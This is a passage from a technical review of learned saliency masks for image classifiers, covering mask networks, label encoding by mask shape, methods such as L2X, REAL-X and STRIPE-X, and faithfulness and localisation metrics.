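2. Each class s has its own learned list of numbers C(s). The network multiplies the features in every cell by sigmoid(X · C(s)), where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A sum of 4 leaves the features almost intact, at 0.98 of their value, and a sum of −4 reduces them to 0.02. This filter roughly locates the class.
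3. The network repeatedly doubles the resolution and combines the result with the ResNet's features of the same resolution, which sharpens the outline.
4. The last layer outputs two numbers, p and q, for each position, and the mask value is |p| / (|p| + |q|). For example, 3 and −1 give 0.75. The program then enlarges the mask four times to the size of the picture.

When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct label during training, the network did not use the class selector and marked the main object every time. They therefore gave it a false label 30 per cent of the time and applied only the size penalty in those cases. An empty mask minimises that penalty, so the network has to use the label. In their examples, it marked nothing for "Irish setter" in a picture without one, and it left out the cat when the label was "desk". They also used their random mixture of fills during training.

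The finished network processes more than a hundred pictures a second. With GoogLeNet as the classifier, its localisation error was 36.9 per cent, compared with 43.1 for Fong and Vedaldi's search and 46.3 for a box in the centre. A network trained on human-drawn boxes had an error of 34.3 per cent.

Dabkowski and Gal trained a separate mask network for each of three classifiers. The error was 39.8 per cent for AlexNet, an older network, and 36.7 per cent for ResNet-50. The masks for AlexNet were somewhat larger, which they attribute to AlexNet needing more evidence. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar. Those two classifiers may rely on the same regions, but all three mask networks also use the same ResNet-50 features. SEAMS, which searches for a mask separately for each picture, found much less overlap between the masks of its two classifiers. The shared features may therefore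 account for part of the similarity.

The false labels come from the dataset, not from the classifier. If the classifier wrongly detects a bottle in a picture, "bottle" still counts as a false label, and training pushes the network towards an empty mask. A user who wants to know why the classifier detected a bottle may then get no answer.

### Training against a pool of classifiers

A mask network can also learn to exploit one classifier's quirks. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, avoid this by changing the classifier during training. They also aim to mark every region that any good classifier could use, rather than only the regions that one classifier does use. In their example, each picture consists of two identical halves, so one classifier could use only the left half and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A mask for either classifier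 would cover one half, but a mask for all possible classifiers has to cover both.

Training alternates between two networks.

1. The classifier takes a small training step on a mixture of untouched pictures and pictures from which the current mask has removed the marked region. This teaches it to use whatever evidence the mask has missed.
2. The program saves copies of the classifier at intervals, up to about 30. It then picks the newest version half of the time and an older one otherwise.
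3. The mask network takes a step that makes the chosen classifier less certain about the picture once the marked region is gone, with a penalty on the size of the region.

Żołna and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. They prefer high entropy to a low score for the correct class because a mask could lower that score by making one breed of dog look like another while leaving most of the dog visible. Entropy would then stay low because the classifier would be confident about the second breed. They apply the size penalty only when the mask has changed the classifier's prediction, which avoids shrinking a mask before it has removed enough.

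Training the mask network against a pool of changing classifiers gave a localisation error of 36.1 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent when it was trained against one fixed classifier. Across ten training runs, the error ranged from 36.0 to 36.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from letting the classifier keep learning, since using only the newest classifier instead of the pool still gave 36.5 per cent.

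The masks trained with the fixed classifier contained artefacts. Most other classifiers failed when the regions these masks marked were removed, but their accuracy rose dramatically once Żołna and colleagues filled the gaps by simple inpainting. Much of the evidence must therefore have remained around the gaps. Inpainting didn't help in this way when the masks had been trained with changing classifiers. Those masks were also much smoother, although the objective has no smoothness penalty.

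### The Explainer and its area bounds

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, again keep the classifier fixed. Their mask network, the Explainer, has the architecture of a segmentation system and outputs a separate mask for every class in one pass. They train it from scratch so that it doesn't use knowledge learned from human-drawn outlines. They explain two classifiers, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50, which can each recognise several classes in the same picture.

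During training, the program merges the masks of all classes present in the image by taking the highest value at each pixel. The loss rewards correct classification of the merged region and high entropy in the classifier's output when that region is removed. It also penalises large or uneven masks, including those for absent classes.

The Explainer replaces the fixed mask area of extremal perturbations with a minimum share a and a maximum share b. For each class present in the image, the program sorts the mask values from largest to smallest, then penalises values below 1 within the first share a and values above 0 beyond the first share b. With ten pixels and bounds of 20 and 50 per cent, a mask with three pixels at 1 and the rest at 0 has no penalty. The penalty is 0.1 with one pixel at 1, 0.2 with seven, and 0.29 with every pixel at 0.3. The network can adapt the area to the object within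 these bounds, but the loss also includes the average value of the merged mask, which still favours smaller masks.

The resulting masks depend strongly on the class. For test pictures containing cats, VGG-16 gave "cat" an average probability of 73 per cent. Applying the cat mask lowered this to 61 per cent, and applying the dog mask lowered it to 6 per cent. When Stalder and colleagues trained the same architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss, the probability of "cat" was still 59 per cent with the dog mask, so those masks hardly distinguished cats from dogs. This comparison didn't use Dabkowski and Gal's own network.

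The Explainer learns which masks to merge from the dataset's labels, not from the classifier's predictions. Stalder and colleagues chose the labels partly so that the Explainer would learn to mark classes the classifier misses, and they assume that the classifier makes few mistakes on its training pictures. In rare cases, the strongest mask belonged to a class other than the classifier's top prediction. They suggest that the Explainer "might have learned to detect those objects better than the classifier itself". This would help an object detector, but an explanation of the classifier shouldn't include objects that the classifier missed.

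In other examples, the Explainer's masks also reflected the classifier's errors. The classifier gave "bottle" a probability above 60 per cent in one picture without a bottle, and the Explainer marked a region for it. For trains, the mask included the tracks, which several other methods also marked as important.

### Phang and colleagues' ablation

These mask networks differ in so many ways that their results don't show which design choices help. Phang and colleagues tested the choices one group at a time, keeping the best setting from each group when they tested the next. Their simple mask network passes features from a ResNet-50 classifier through two convolutional layers and isn't given the label. In the "changing" column below, the classifier keeps learning and the program draws from a pool of 30 saved versions. The figures are localisation errors in per cent on 50,000 photographs held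 out from training. Marking the whole photograph gives an error of 50.9.

| Training of the mask network | Fixed classifier | Changing classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation only | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Deletion only | 41.2 | 34.0 |
| High entropy after removal only | 39.7 | 34.3 |
| Preservation and deletion | 38.0 | 33.8 |
| Preservation and high entropy | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| Same, features from layer group 1 only | 48.2 | 71.9 |
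| Same, group 3 only | 43.9 | 45.1 |
| Same, group 5 only | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| Same, groups 4 and 5 | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| Groups 4 and 5, blur fill | 36.2 | 34.2 |
| Groups 4 and 5, inpainting with CA-GAN | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| Groups 4 and 5, inpainting with DFNet | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| CA-GAN and binary masks | 42.9 | 38.1 |

Combining preservation with high entropy gave the lowest error in both columns. Changing the classifier lowered the error in most rows, but not with preservation alone or when the mask network received features only from group 1 or only from group 3. The paper describes both removal objectives as extremely poor with a fixed classifier, but its figures don't support this because all three single objectives had errors of about 40 per cent.

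The classifier's last two groups of layers, whose feature grids are coarse, were almost as useful as all five groups together, and the first group alone was nearly useless. These results suggest that the classifier's late layers already contain the information needed to locate an object, and that the mask network mainly has to extract it.

Neither inpainting nor binary masks reduced the error. Binary masks were 3.5 points worse than soft masks that used the same inpainter with a fixed classifier, and 4.5 points worse with changing ones. Phang and colleagues note that most soft masks already had values close to 0 or 1, so there was little to gain from forcing them to be binary. DFNet did improve the saliency metric, which rewards small regions that the classifier still recognises.

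On ImageNet's official validation set, the best design had an error of 35.8 per cent with changing classifiers and 39.7 per cent with a fixed one. The version with a fixed classifier did worse than Dabkowski and Gal's network, which has the advantage of being given the correct label.

Training needed little data. With ten photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, the error was 38.5 per cent, which is 0.7 percentage points higher than with all the training photographs and the same number of steps, and 2.7 points higher than for the fully trained network. The variety of classes mattered more than the number of photographs. Ten photographs from each of 1,000 classes gave better results than 125 from each of 100 classes, although the second set was larger.

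Phang and colleagues made all of these choices by selecting the setting in each group with the lowest localisation error. They also computed pixel average precision, which compares the mask with a detailed outline of the object at every possible cut-off. By that measure they would have chosen differently, because deletion alone with a fixed classifier scored 64.2, higher than any other design in the study. Since both measures compare the mask with an object that a person has marked, the ablation shows how to train a network to find objects but not which design best explains a classifier.

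### A mask for many classifiers doesn't explain one

Phang and colleagues warn that what a mask shows depends on whether training uses a fixed classifier or changing ones. With a fixed classifier, the mask should show what matters to that classifier, while training against changing classifiers should produce a mask that shows everything that could matter to some classifier, so it may be inadequate for interpreting any particular one.

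For example, a mask network trained only against the classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow would have to mark the snow. If the classifier keeps learning from pictures without the snow, it has to start using the bear, and the mask network then has to cover the bear as well. The final mask shows a bear in snow, so a user could reasonably conclude that the original classifier recognises bears and miss the fault that the mask was supposed to reveal. Classifiers that learn from masked pictures may also start to recognise a class from the shape of the mask.

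The results of Żołna and colleagues on unfamiliar classes support the same conclusion. They trained the mask network and the classifiers on 800 of ImageNet's classes and tested the masks on the other 200, divided into three groups. The errors were 37.9, 39.3 and 40.0 per cent, only one to three points higher than after training on all 1,000 classes. This is an advantage for locating objects, as Żołna and colleagues say, but the classifiers had no output for these 200 classes, so the masks can't have explained a decision to choose one of them. The network had learned what objects in ImageNet photographs generally look like.

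### VISION DIFFMASK and Activation Matching

A mask network can learn from the classifier's output instead of the dataset's labels. *VISION DIFFMASK* does this for vision transformers. Small networks take the activations of the transformer's layers as input and predict a gate for each image patch. They are trained to keep as few patches as possible while holding the predicted probabilities of all classes close to their original values. If the transformer classifies a dog as a cat, it should still do so when given the masked image.

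In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) also try to preserve the classifier's internal activations. A small U-Net outputs a binary mask, and a ResNet-18 receives both the original image and the masked one. The loss compares the two images' activations at five layers, their class probabilities and their top labels. Further terms favour small, smooth masks with values near 0 or 1, and require the label to stay the same when random content replaces the black background.

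The published masks are very small. One for a dog kept about 5 per cent of the pixels, and one for an otter kept about 2 per cent, mostly the face and fur. When the network mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paint brush, the mask covered the decorative print on the seat. When it mistook a stinkhorn mushroom for a goldfish, the mask included much of the background.

These examples fit the idea that the masks follow the classifier, but the paper reports no measurements over a set of pictures and no comparison with other methods. The masks may also preserve the activations poorly. Early layers respond to small areas of the picture, so blacking out 98 per cent of it should change most of what they compute. For the dog, the network was even more confident with the mask than without it, so the output changed too. Suhail and colleagues weighted the size penalty heavily, and a lighter penalty gave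 masks that covered the whole dog. It is also unclear from the paper whether one U-Net serves many pictures or each picture needs its own. If each needs its own, the method is a per-image search that uses a network to store the mask.

### Regularisation and bias

Dabkowski and Gal admit that a mask network could in theory learn to produce artefacts, but they argue that the network acts as a regulariser, making some masks more likely than others. While a search can adjust thousands of values to fit the quirks of one picture, a mask network has to handle 250,000 pictures with a single set of weights, so it can use only patterns that work repeatedly. Their method's lower localisation error and sharper masks are consistent with this argument.

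The argument works against patterns that depend on one picture, but some artefacts depend mainly on the classifier. A linear classifier has the same weights for every picture, so a network could learn which pixels to dim and do the same in new pictures. Żołna and colleagues saw this problem with a real classifier. Their network trained on many pictures but still produced artefacts when the classifier was fixed, and its localisation error was 53.5 per cent. Phang and colleagues got 39.7 per cent with a fixed classifier, a smoothness penalty and a second objective. Training on many pictures therefore doesn't replace the other defences, and Dabkowski and Gal also used a smoothness penalty and random fills.

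Conversely, the network may regularise too much. Objects in photographs tend to be compact and central, and a mask that covers the whole object usually passes both the preservation and the deletion test. A mask network can therefore do well in training by learning to outline objects, even if the classifier uses only a part of each. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their network might have biases and suggest studying them. They also trained a mask network on CIFAR-10 from random weights, and its masks were still clear, so clear masks don't require a pretrained encoder. But this rules out only the pretrained encoder as a source of bias, since the network can still learn the typical shape of objects from the training pictures.

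The train tracks and the imaginary bottle show that a mask network trained against a fixed classifier can mark more than the labelled object. The evidence that mask networks learn to find objects is strongest where the classifiers change during training, but finding objects is the aim of that method. With a fixed classifier, the risk of a wrong mask is greatest on unusual pictures, where the classifier may rely on something that rarely mattered during training. The mask network has had little chance to learn about these cases, which are often the ones that need explaining.

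A per-image search is therefore the safer choice for a single disputed decision, because every step depends on how the classifier responds to that picture. Dabkowski and Gal's network doesn't use the classifier after training, so its masks would stay the same if someone replaced the classifier. The minimum check on such a mask is to run the classifier on the composite, with more than one fill, and see whether the marked region preserves the output.

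## Masks that give away the label by their shape

A composite shows both the pixels that a mask kept and where the mask lies. If the mask's shape or position differs by class, a classifier can infer the label from that alone, and the kept pixels explain nothing. Researchers call this encoding.

Artefacts and encoding can both make a mask misleading. An artefact exploits the quirks of an existing classifier and can produce any label, including a wrong one. With encoding, the mask network predicts the label from the whole picture and passes it on through the mask, so the label is usually right. Encoding works only if the classifier responds to the mask's position. A classifier can learn whatever code the masks follow if it trains on masked images, but after training only on ordinary photographs it may still respond to a familiar outline, such as that of sunglasses. Changing the fill often exposes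 an artefact but may not expose encoding, because the mask's outline stays visible.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs. A mask network keeps only the top-left pixel of every cat picture and only the bottom-right pixel of every dog picture, and the rest of each picture becomes grey. A new classifier trained on these composites soon learns that a visible pixel at the top left means "cat", and it gets every picture right. If each corner colour is equally common in both classes, the pixel's colour doesn't help to identify the animal, so a classifier given the top-left pixel of every picture would be right only half the time. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) illustrates the problem with a similar example.

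The mask network must have recognised the animal to select which corner to keep. It may have used the ears or the lawn behind the dog, but the mask highlights neither.

### L2X and INVASE

The risk is greatest when one network learns to select pixels while another learns to classify the selection. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a method of this kind, L2X. It looks for the k pixels or patches that carry the most information about a fixed classifier's output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Computing it requires the probability of each label given the selected pixels alone, which an ordinary classifier doesn't provide. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second network, the predictor, to estimate it. They maximise

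average over pictures of [sum over labels y of P(y | whole picture) × log Q(y | masked picture)],

where P is the fixed classifier's probability and Q is the predictor's. Training repeats four steps.

1. The selector network computes a weight for every patch from the whole picture.
2. The program makes k random draws according to these weights, using the Concrete distribution so that derivatives exist. Each patch's mask value is the highest value it received in any draw.
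3. The predictor receives the picture multiplied by the mask, so removed patches become zero, and outputs its probabilities.
4. A gradient step updates both networks.

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected features vary from picture to picture. Its selector makes a separate yes-or-no draw for each feature, and the objective penalises the number kept. A third network, the baseline, classifies the whole input. Subtracting its score reduces noise in the training signal without changing which solution is best.

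Neither objective gives a better score to real evidence than to a mask whose shape encodes the label. If the selector happens to keep the top-left corner slightly more often for cats, the predictor can learn this, and the selector then gets a better score for doing it more often. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the interpretation of L2X in terms of information holds only if the predictor outputs the true probabilities given the selected values. A predictor that also uses the positions of those values does not output these probabilities.

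Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights. With only 4 of 49 patches visible, the network gave the same label as for the full image in 95.8 per cent of cases. It had never trained on the selector's masks, so it couldn't have learned to read the label from their shape. A predictor trained on those masks could learn to do this, so its accuracy is not a safe measure of their quality.

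### Why one pixel is enough

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) use a counting argument to prove that encoding is the best possible solution to such an objective. They assume that the picture fully determines the label, that there are at least as many pixels as classes, and that each extra visible pixel raises the penalty.

1. A picture of D pixels has D + 1 masks with at most one visible pixel, including the empty mask.
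2. If there are no more than D classes, the selector can use a different mask for each class, and the predictor can learn which mask stands for which class.
3. The predictions are then perfect, so a larger mask can't improve them and only adds to the penalty.
4. The best solution therefore never keeps more than one pixel.

The proof also assumes that removed pixels take a value that no real pixel has. If the fill and the kept pixel were both black, the predictor couldn't tell where the kept pixel was.

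A coarse grid does little to stop masks from encoding the label. A 7-by-7 grid has 1 + 49 + 1,176 = 1,226 masks with at most two visible patches, enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own mask. When the label is uncertain, a mask can stand for a set of probabilities, such as 70 per cent "cat" and 30 per cent "dog". A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 307,721 masks with at most two visible pixels, so the selector could encode probabilities in very fine steps.

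To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on randomly masked images. Each pixel is visible with a probability of one half, whatever the picture shows, so the mask carries no information about the label. They then compared several methods on handwritten digits, including their own, REAL-X, and a control, BASE-X, which is trained similarly but with a jointly trained predictor. For each method, they chose the smallest masks that kept its accuracy within 5 per cent of the 97.8 per cent reached by a network given the full images.

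| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96 per cent accuracy with a single pixel per image, but EVAL-X, given the same pixels, did hardly better than guessing. BASE-X kept few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7, as you would expect if an almost empty mask had become a code for the label.

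The 11.4 per cent is only a rough measure of what one pixel reveals. A random mask leaves about 392 of the 784 pixels visible and almost never fewer than 340, so EVAL-X had practically no training on single pixels. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against networks that they trained separately for every possible selection, but only on synthetic data with 11 features and 2,048 selections. The conclusion about L2X doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit 96 per cent of the time.

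### REAL-X and its random masks

REAL-X trains the predictor only on random masks, as in EVAL-X, so the predictor cannot learn a code from the selector's masks. The selector then learns to keep a small set of pixels from which this predictor can recognise the class, and keeping a meaningless corner pixel has no benefit.

On the digits, REAL-X's masks followed the strokes or covered regions that distinguish one digit from another. Part of its lead in the table arises because EVAL-X is trained in the same way as REAL-X's own predictor. In a more independent test, two radiologists ranked the four methods' masks on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

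Jethani and colleagues also describe a less obvious way for a mask to hide evidence. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting death. A jointly trained selector can use the troponin result to choose between the two images and then leave the result out, because the predictor can infer it from which image is visible. The explanation then includes the relevant image but omits the test result that made it relevant.

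Jethani and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets in which one feature determined which of the others affected the label. REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the other methods did so in 24 to 62 per cent of cases.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues give a definition that covers both the corner pixels and the missing blood test. Let v be the set of visible pixels and a their values. A mask encodes if, for selections that occur with a probability above zero,

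P(label | pixels v have values a, and the mask selected v) ≠ P(label | pixels v have values a).

In the corner example, the probability of "cat" given the colour of the top-left pixel is 0.5. It rises to 1 when we also know that the mask selected this pixel, so the mask encodes. A mask that always keeps the centre of the picture can't encode, because its position never changes. The definition applies to binary masks, but soft masks can encode in more ways, since each mask value can vary as well as the position. To explain a classifier instead of the data, we use the classifier's output as the label.

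Puli and colleagues tested the definition on images they built from four patches. The two patches on the left showed a colour, and each patch on the right showed a cat or a dog. If the colour was blue, the upper animal determined the label, and if it was red, the lower one did.

Suppose a mask shows only the animal that determines the label. If both colours and both animals are equally common and independent, the label is "dog" with probability 0.75 when there is a dog in the upper patch. If we also know that the mask selected this patch, the colour must be blue and the probability rises to 1. The mask therefore encodes information about the label, even though it always shows a relevant animal. A complete explanation would also include a colour patch.

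To penalise this, Puli and colleagues propose a score called STRIPE-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × (information about the label that the mask's selection adds to the visible values).

Here the EVAL-X score is the average logarithm of the probability that an EVAL-X model gives the correct label. The weight α was 20 in all experiments. The table also includes ROAR, an earlier test that retrains a classifier after removing the marked pixels. Higher values are better in every column.

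| Mask | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that matters | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position stands for the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Patch that best supports the likely label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal that matters | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gave two of the encoding masks the same score as the complete explanation. EVAL-X ranked the complete explanation first, and Puli and colleagues prove that a mask with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But when mask size is limited, that score may be unattainable, and EVAL-X can then score an encoding mask higher than a non-encoding one. With a large enough α, STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding mask above every encoding one.

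REAL-X failed this test. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour for every image in the dataset. Random masks stop the predictor from learning a code, but the selector still uses the whole picture to decide what to show. With one patch, the correct label gets a probability of 0.75 if the relevant animal is visible and only 0.5 if a colour is, so the selector does better by showing the animal than the colour. In the synthetic tests by Jethani and colleagues, REAL-X could select several features, so it could include the one that determined the others' relevance.

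STRIPE-X ranks a mask that always shows the lower animal above one that always shows the relevant animal, although many users would learn more from the second. The score is therefore better for detecting encoding than for choosing the most useful mask. It also depends on networks that estimate the probabilities, and Puli and colleagues warn that poor estimates can make a good mask look bad or hide encoding.

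### AIM, ALIGN and Spatial Attention Noise Masking

Several recent image classifiers have built-in masks that their designers present as explanations. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) adds masks at several stages of a convolutional network. At each of these stages, a small network predicts a binary mask that keeps some cells of the feature grid and sets the others to zero. The model merges the masked grids from coarse to fine and classifies the result. The classification loss trains the original network, the mask predictors and the classifiers together. An optional penalty pushes the share of kept cells towards 25 or 35 per cent.

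AIM made classifiers much less dependent on backgrounds. In the hardest version of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, the background matches the type of bird in every training picture. AIM's best setting raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 39.6 to 78.1 per cent. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 89.2 to 90.7 per cent. In a user study, people preferred the AIM network's saliency maps in 70.7 per cent of comparisons.

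Alshami and colleagues describe the result as "what you see causes what you get", but the design doesn't rule out encoding. The classifiers train on the mask predictors' output, as in L2X. A mask predictor could identify the bird and encode the label in its choice of cells, and accuracy on unusual backgrounds would still rise. The published masks mostly cover birds, so a crude code like the corner pixels is unlikely. The masks also act on a late feature grid rather than on pixels. Each cell in that grid combines information from a large part of the picture, so a cell over the bird can carry information about the water around it.

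*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ALIGN, a method that alternates between training a mask network and training a classifier. While the classifier is fixed, the mask network learns to make the probability of the correct class high for the kept region and low for the removed region, with penalties for large or rough masks. The classifier then learns to label whole images, with an added loss term that pulls its Grad-CAM map towards the mask.

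ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training on six of eight image collections. The largest gain was from 77.9 to 83.6 per cent, and the largest loss was from 76.4 to 72.5 per cent. When Hong and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, ALIGN beat ordinary training in eight of twelve pairings.

This design largely prevents an invented code because the classifier never trains on masked images. Hong and colleagues applied the masks to classifiers that had trained without the mask network, and these were more accurate with ALIGN's masks than with outlines from Segment Anything. The masks therefore don't depend on a private code between two networks, though they could still work partly through a recognisable silhouette or an artefact. The final prediction also uses the whole image, so it can rely on evidence outside the mask. Training makes the mask agree with the Grad-CAM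 map, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The system in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, from August 2026, is closest to L2X. A U-Net produces a soft mask, and noise with the same average and spread as the picture fills the removed areas. A ResNet-18 classifies both the composite and the original picture. Five equally weighted losses train the two networks together. Two measure classification errors, one for each version of the picture. Two more control the smoothness of the mask and the distribution of its values. The last keeps the classifier's embeddings (its internal summaries) of the two versions close together.

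| Test | Ordinary ResNet-18 | New system, whole picture | New system, masked picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet with swapped backgrounds | 57.2% | 57.3% | 60.0% |

The accuracy of 68.0 per cent on ImageNet is impressive given an average mask value of about one half, but nothing in the design stops the masks from encoding the label in their shape. The classifier trains on the mask network's own masks and can learn what their shapes mean. Training it on whole pictures as well doesn't prevent this. The embedding loss doesn't either, because a classifier that inferred "jay" from the outline of a mask could still produce an embedding typical of jays. The loss on the distribution of mask values makes a mask with a single visible pixel unlikely, but it doesn't restrict where the high values lie.

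The drop in accuracy on masked pictures is mild evidence that the masks do not strongly encode the label, since a mask that reliably gave away the label would have prevented most of the drop. The insertion test is less reassuring than it seems. As pixels were added in the order of the mask, the average class probability levelled off when about half were visible, which the paper interprets as evidence that the masks are faithful. However, the test used the classifier that had trained with the masks, and at that point the visible region has roughly the shape of the mask. A classifier that recognised the shape would produce the same curve.

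### When the classifier receives only what the mask keeps

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking* describes its masks as "faithful to the masked prediction by nature". The argument runs as follows.

1. The classifier receives only the composite.
2. The removed pixels therefore can't affect its answer.
3. The kept pixels must therefore be sufficient evidence for the answer.

The first premise has a real benefit. The classifier has trained on composites, which should reduce missingness bias.

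The second step leaves out the mask network, which uses the whole picture to choose the mask. The removed pixels can therefore affect the answer by changing where the mask lies. The corner example fully satisfies the first premise, but its pixels are not evidence of anything. A soft mask also leaves pixels with low mask values faintly visible, and a classifier trained on such pictures can learn to use them. The argument also applies only to the masked prediction. The same network may use different evidence when it gives the same label to the whole picture.

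A simple check is to apply the mask from a cat picture to a dog picture. If the classifier predicts "cat", the mask's shape or position probably determined the prediction. This check would detect the corner-pixel encoding, but it could miss a mask that shows the relevant animal and hides the colour that made it relevant. Detecting such a mask requires measuring how much information the mask's selection adds to the visible pixels, as in STRIPE-X.

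## How masks are tested for faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects which pixels the classifier used. For an ordinary network and photograph, nobody knows which pixels those were, so researchers can't check a mask against the right answer. They measure something related instead, such as how well the mask covers the object (localisation) or how the classifier's output changes when the marked pixels are removed. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) applies nine such measures to fifteen methods and treats faithfulness and localisation as separate requirements.

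### Finding the object

Localisation tests compare a map with a box or outline that a person drew. Dabkowski and Gal report these localisation errors on ImageNet with GoogLeNet as the classifier:

| Map or box | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal's mask network | 36.9% |
| Excitation backprop | 39.0% |
| Gradient map | 41.7% |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask search | 43.1% |
| Box covering the central half of the picture | 46.3% |
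| Class activation map | 48.1% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 57.8% |
| Box around the whole picture | 59.7% |

The central box beats two published methods even though it is the same for every picture and classifier. It does well because many ImageNet photographs have one large object in the middle. Even a box around the whole picture is right four times in ten.

A more serious problem with localisation tests is that the classifier may not have used the object. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes networks that miss a cow on a beach but find a "herd of sheep" in a green landscape without any sheep. A faithful mask for the second mistake would mark the landscape. These tests also penalise a mask that covers only a dog's face, even if the face was all the classifier needed.

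### Scenes with a known answer

Localisation is a fairer test when the background contains no information. Arras and colleagues therefore use computer-generated scenes of simple shapes on a plain grey surface. A network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the program that generates the question also records which object it is about. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 pictures with 3 to 10 objects each, 39,761 questions about a single object, and 100,000 harder questions that can involve counting or comparing. For the harder questions it isn't obvious which objects matter, so the benchmark provides several outlines, ranging from a strict selection of objects to every object in the scene.

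Two measures compare a map with the outline of an object that covers K pixels:

mass accuracy = (sum of map values on the object) / (sum of map values over the whole picture),

rank accuracy = share of the K highest-valued pixels that lie on the object.

Suppose the sphere covers 100 pixels, and a mask is 1 on 20 of them and 0 everywhere else. Its mass accuracy is a perfect 1. To compute its rank accuracy, the program has to select 80 more pixels from those tied at zero. The result can range from 0.2, if all 80 are background, to 1, if they are the rest of the sphere.

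CLEVR-XAI has the advantage of needing no fill for masked pixels, because the network receives the same kind of picture as in training. But it assumes that the network relies only on the right object, and a network might classify a sphere as tiny by comparing it with nearby objects. Arras and colleagues also left out masks found by optimisation, so their comparison of ten methods doesn't show how well soft masks would perform.

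### Cropping the picture

Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric avoids mask artefacts by giving the classifier the tightest crop around the mask instead of a composite. The score is the logarithm of the crop's share of the image area minus the logarithm of the class probability, so lower is better. A crop that covers a quarter of the image and gets a class probability of 0.8 scores −1.39 + 0.22 = −1.16. A crop half that size with half the probability gets the same score, although the classifier is much less certain.

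The average score was 1.37 for the whole picture, 0.65 for the central box and 0.32 for Dabkowski and Gal's mask network. Human-drawn boxes had the best (lowest) score, 0.28. The people who drew them knew nothing about the classifier, so a good score mainly shows that the box contains a recognisable object and little else. The score also doesn't depend on the shape of the mask inside the rectangle. For example, if a mask marks two small spots in opposite corners, the crop is the entire picture.

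### Insertion and deletion

The insertion and deletion scores measure the classifier's response more directly. They average the class probability as pixels are added or removed in the order the map ranks them. Only this ranking affects the scores, so a map that gives three pixels the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 scores the same as one that gives them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

The insertion score is close to the preservation objective averaged over every possible area, and the deletion score is close to the deletion objective averaged in the same way. When a mask search does well on the score that matches its own objective, the result mainly confirms that the search worked. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network directly on smooth approximations of both scores. During training, the network ranks the squares of a grid, because ranking single pixels would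 let it exploit artefacts.

On a vision transformer, one pass of this network scored 0.611 on insertion, below the 0.638 of TIS, a method that removes patch tokens. Three steps of further optimisation on the test picture raised the score to 0.649. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are only proxies for the quality of an explanation and depend on the fill. They average their results over black, grey and blurred fills. Their comparison doesn't include extremal perturbations or iGOS++.

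The effect of the fill can be large enough to hide differences between maps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* includes random maps as a control. Deleting pixels often failed to separate the random maps from real ones on all four networks tested, and replacing pixels with the average colour failed on the three convolutional ones. On those three, the standard tests ranked SmoothGrad first. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a picture, and its maps tend to be scattered. Scattered holes can disrupt a classifier wherever they fall, so missingness bias may explain part of SmoothGrad's success.

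The paper's own test, which repaints the marked patches with a diffusion model, ranked Grad-CAM or a related method highest. Its rankings also agreed better with people's preferences. But people can't see what a network used, so their preferences measure how convincing a map is rather than how faithful it is.

### High scores from the wrong evidence

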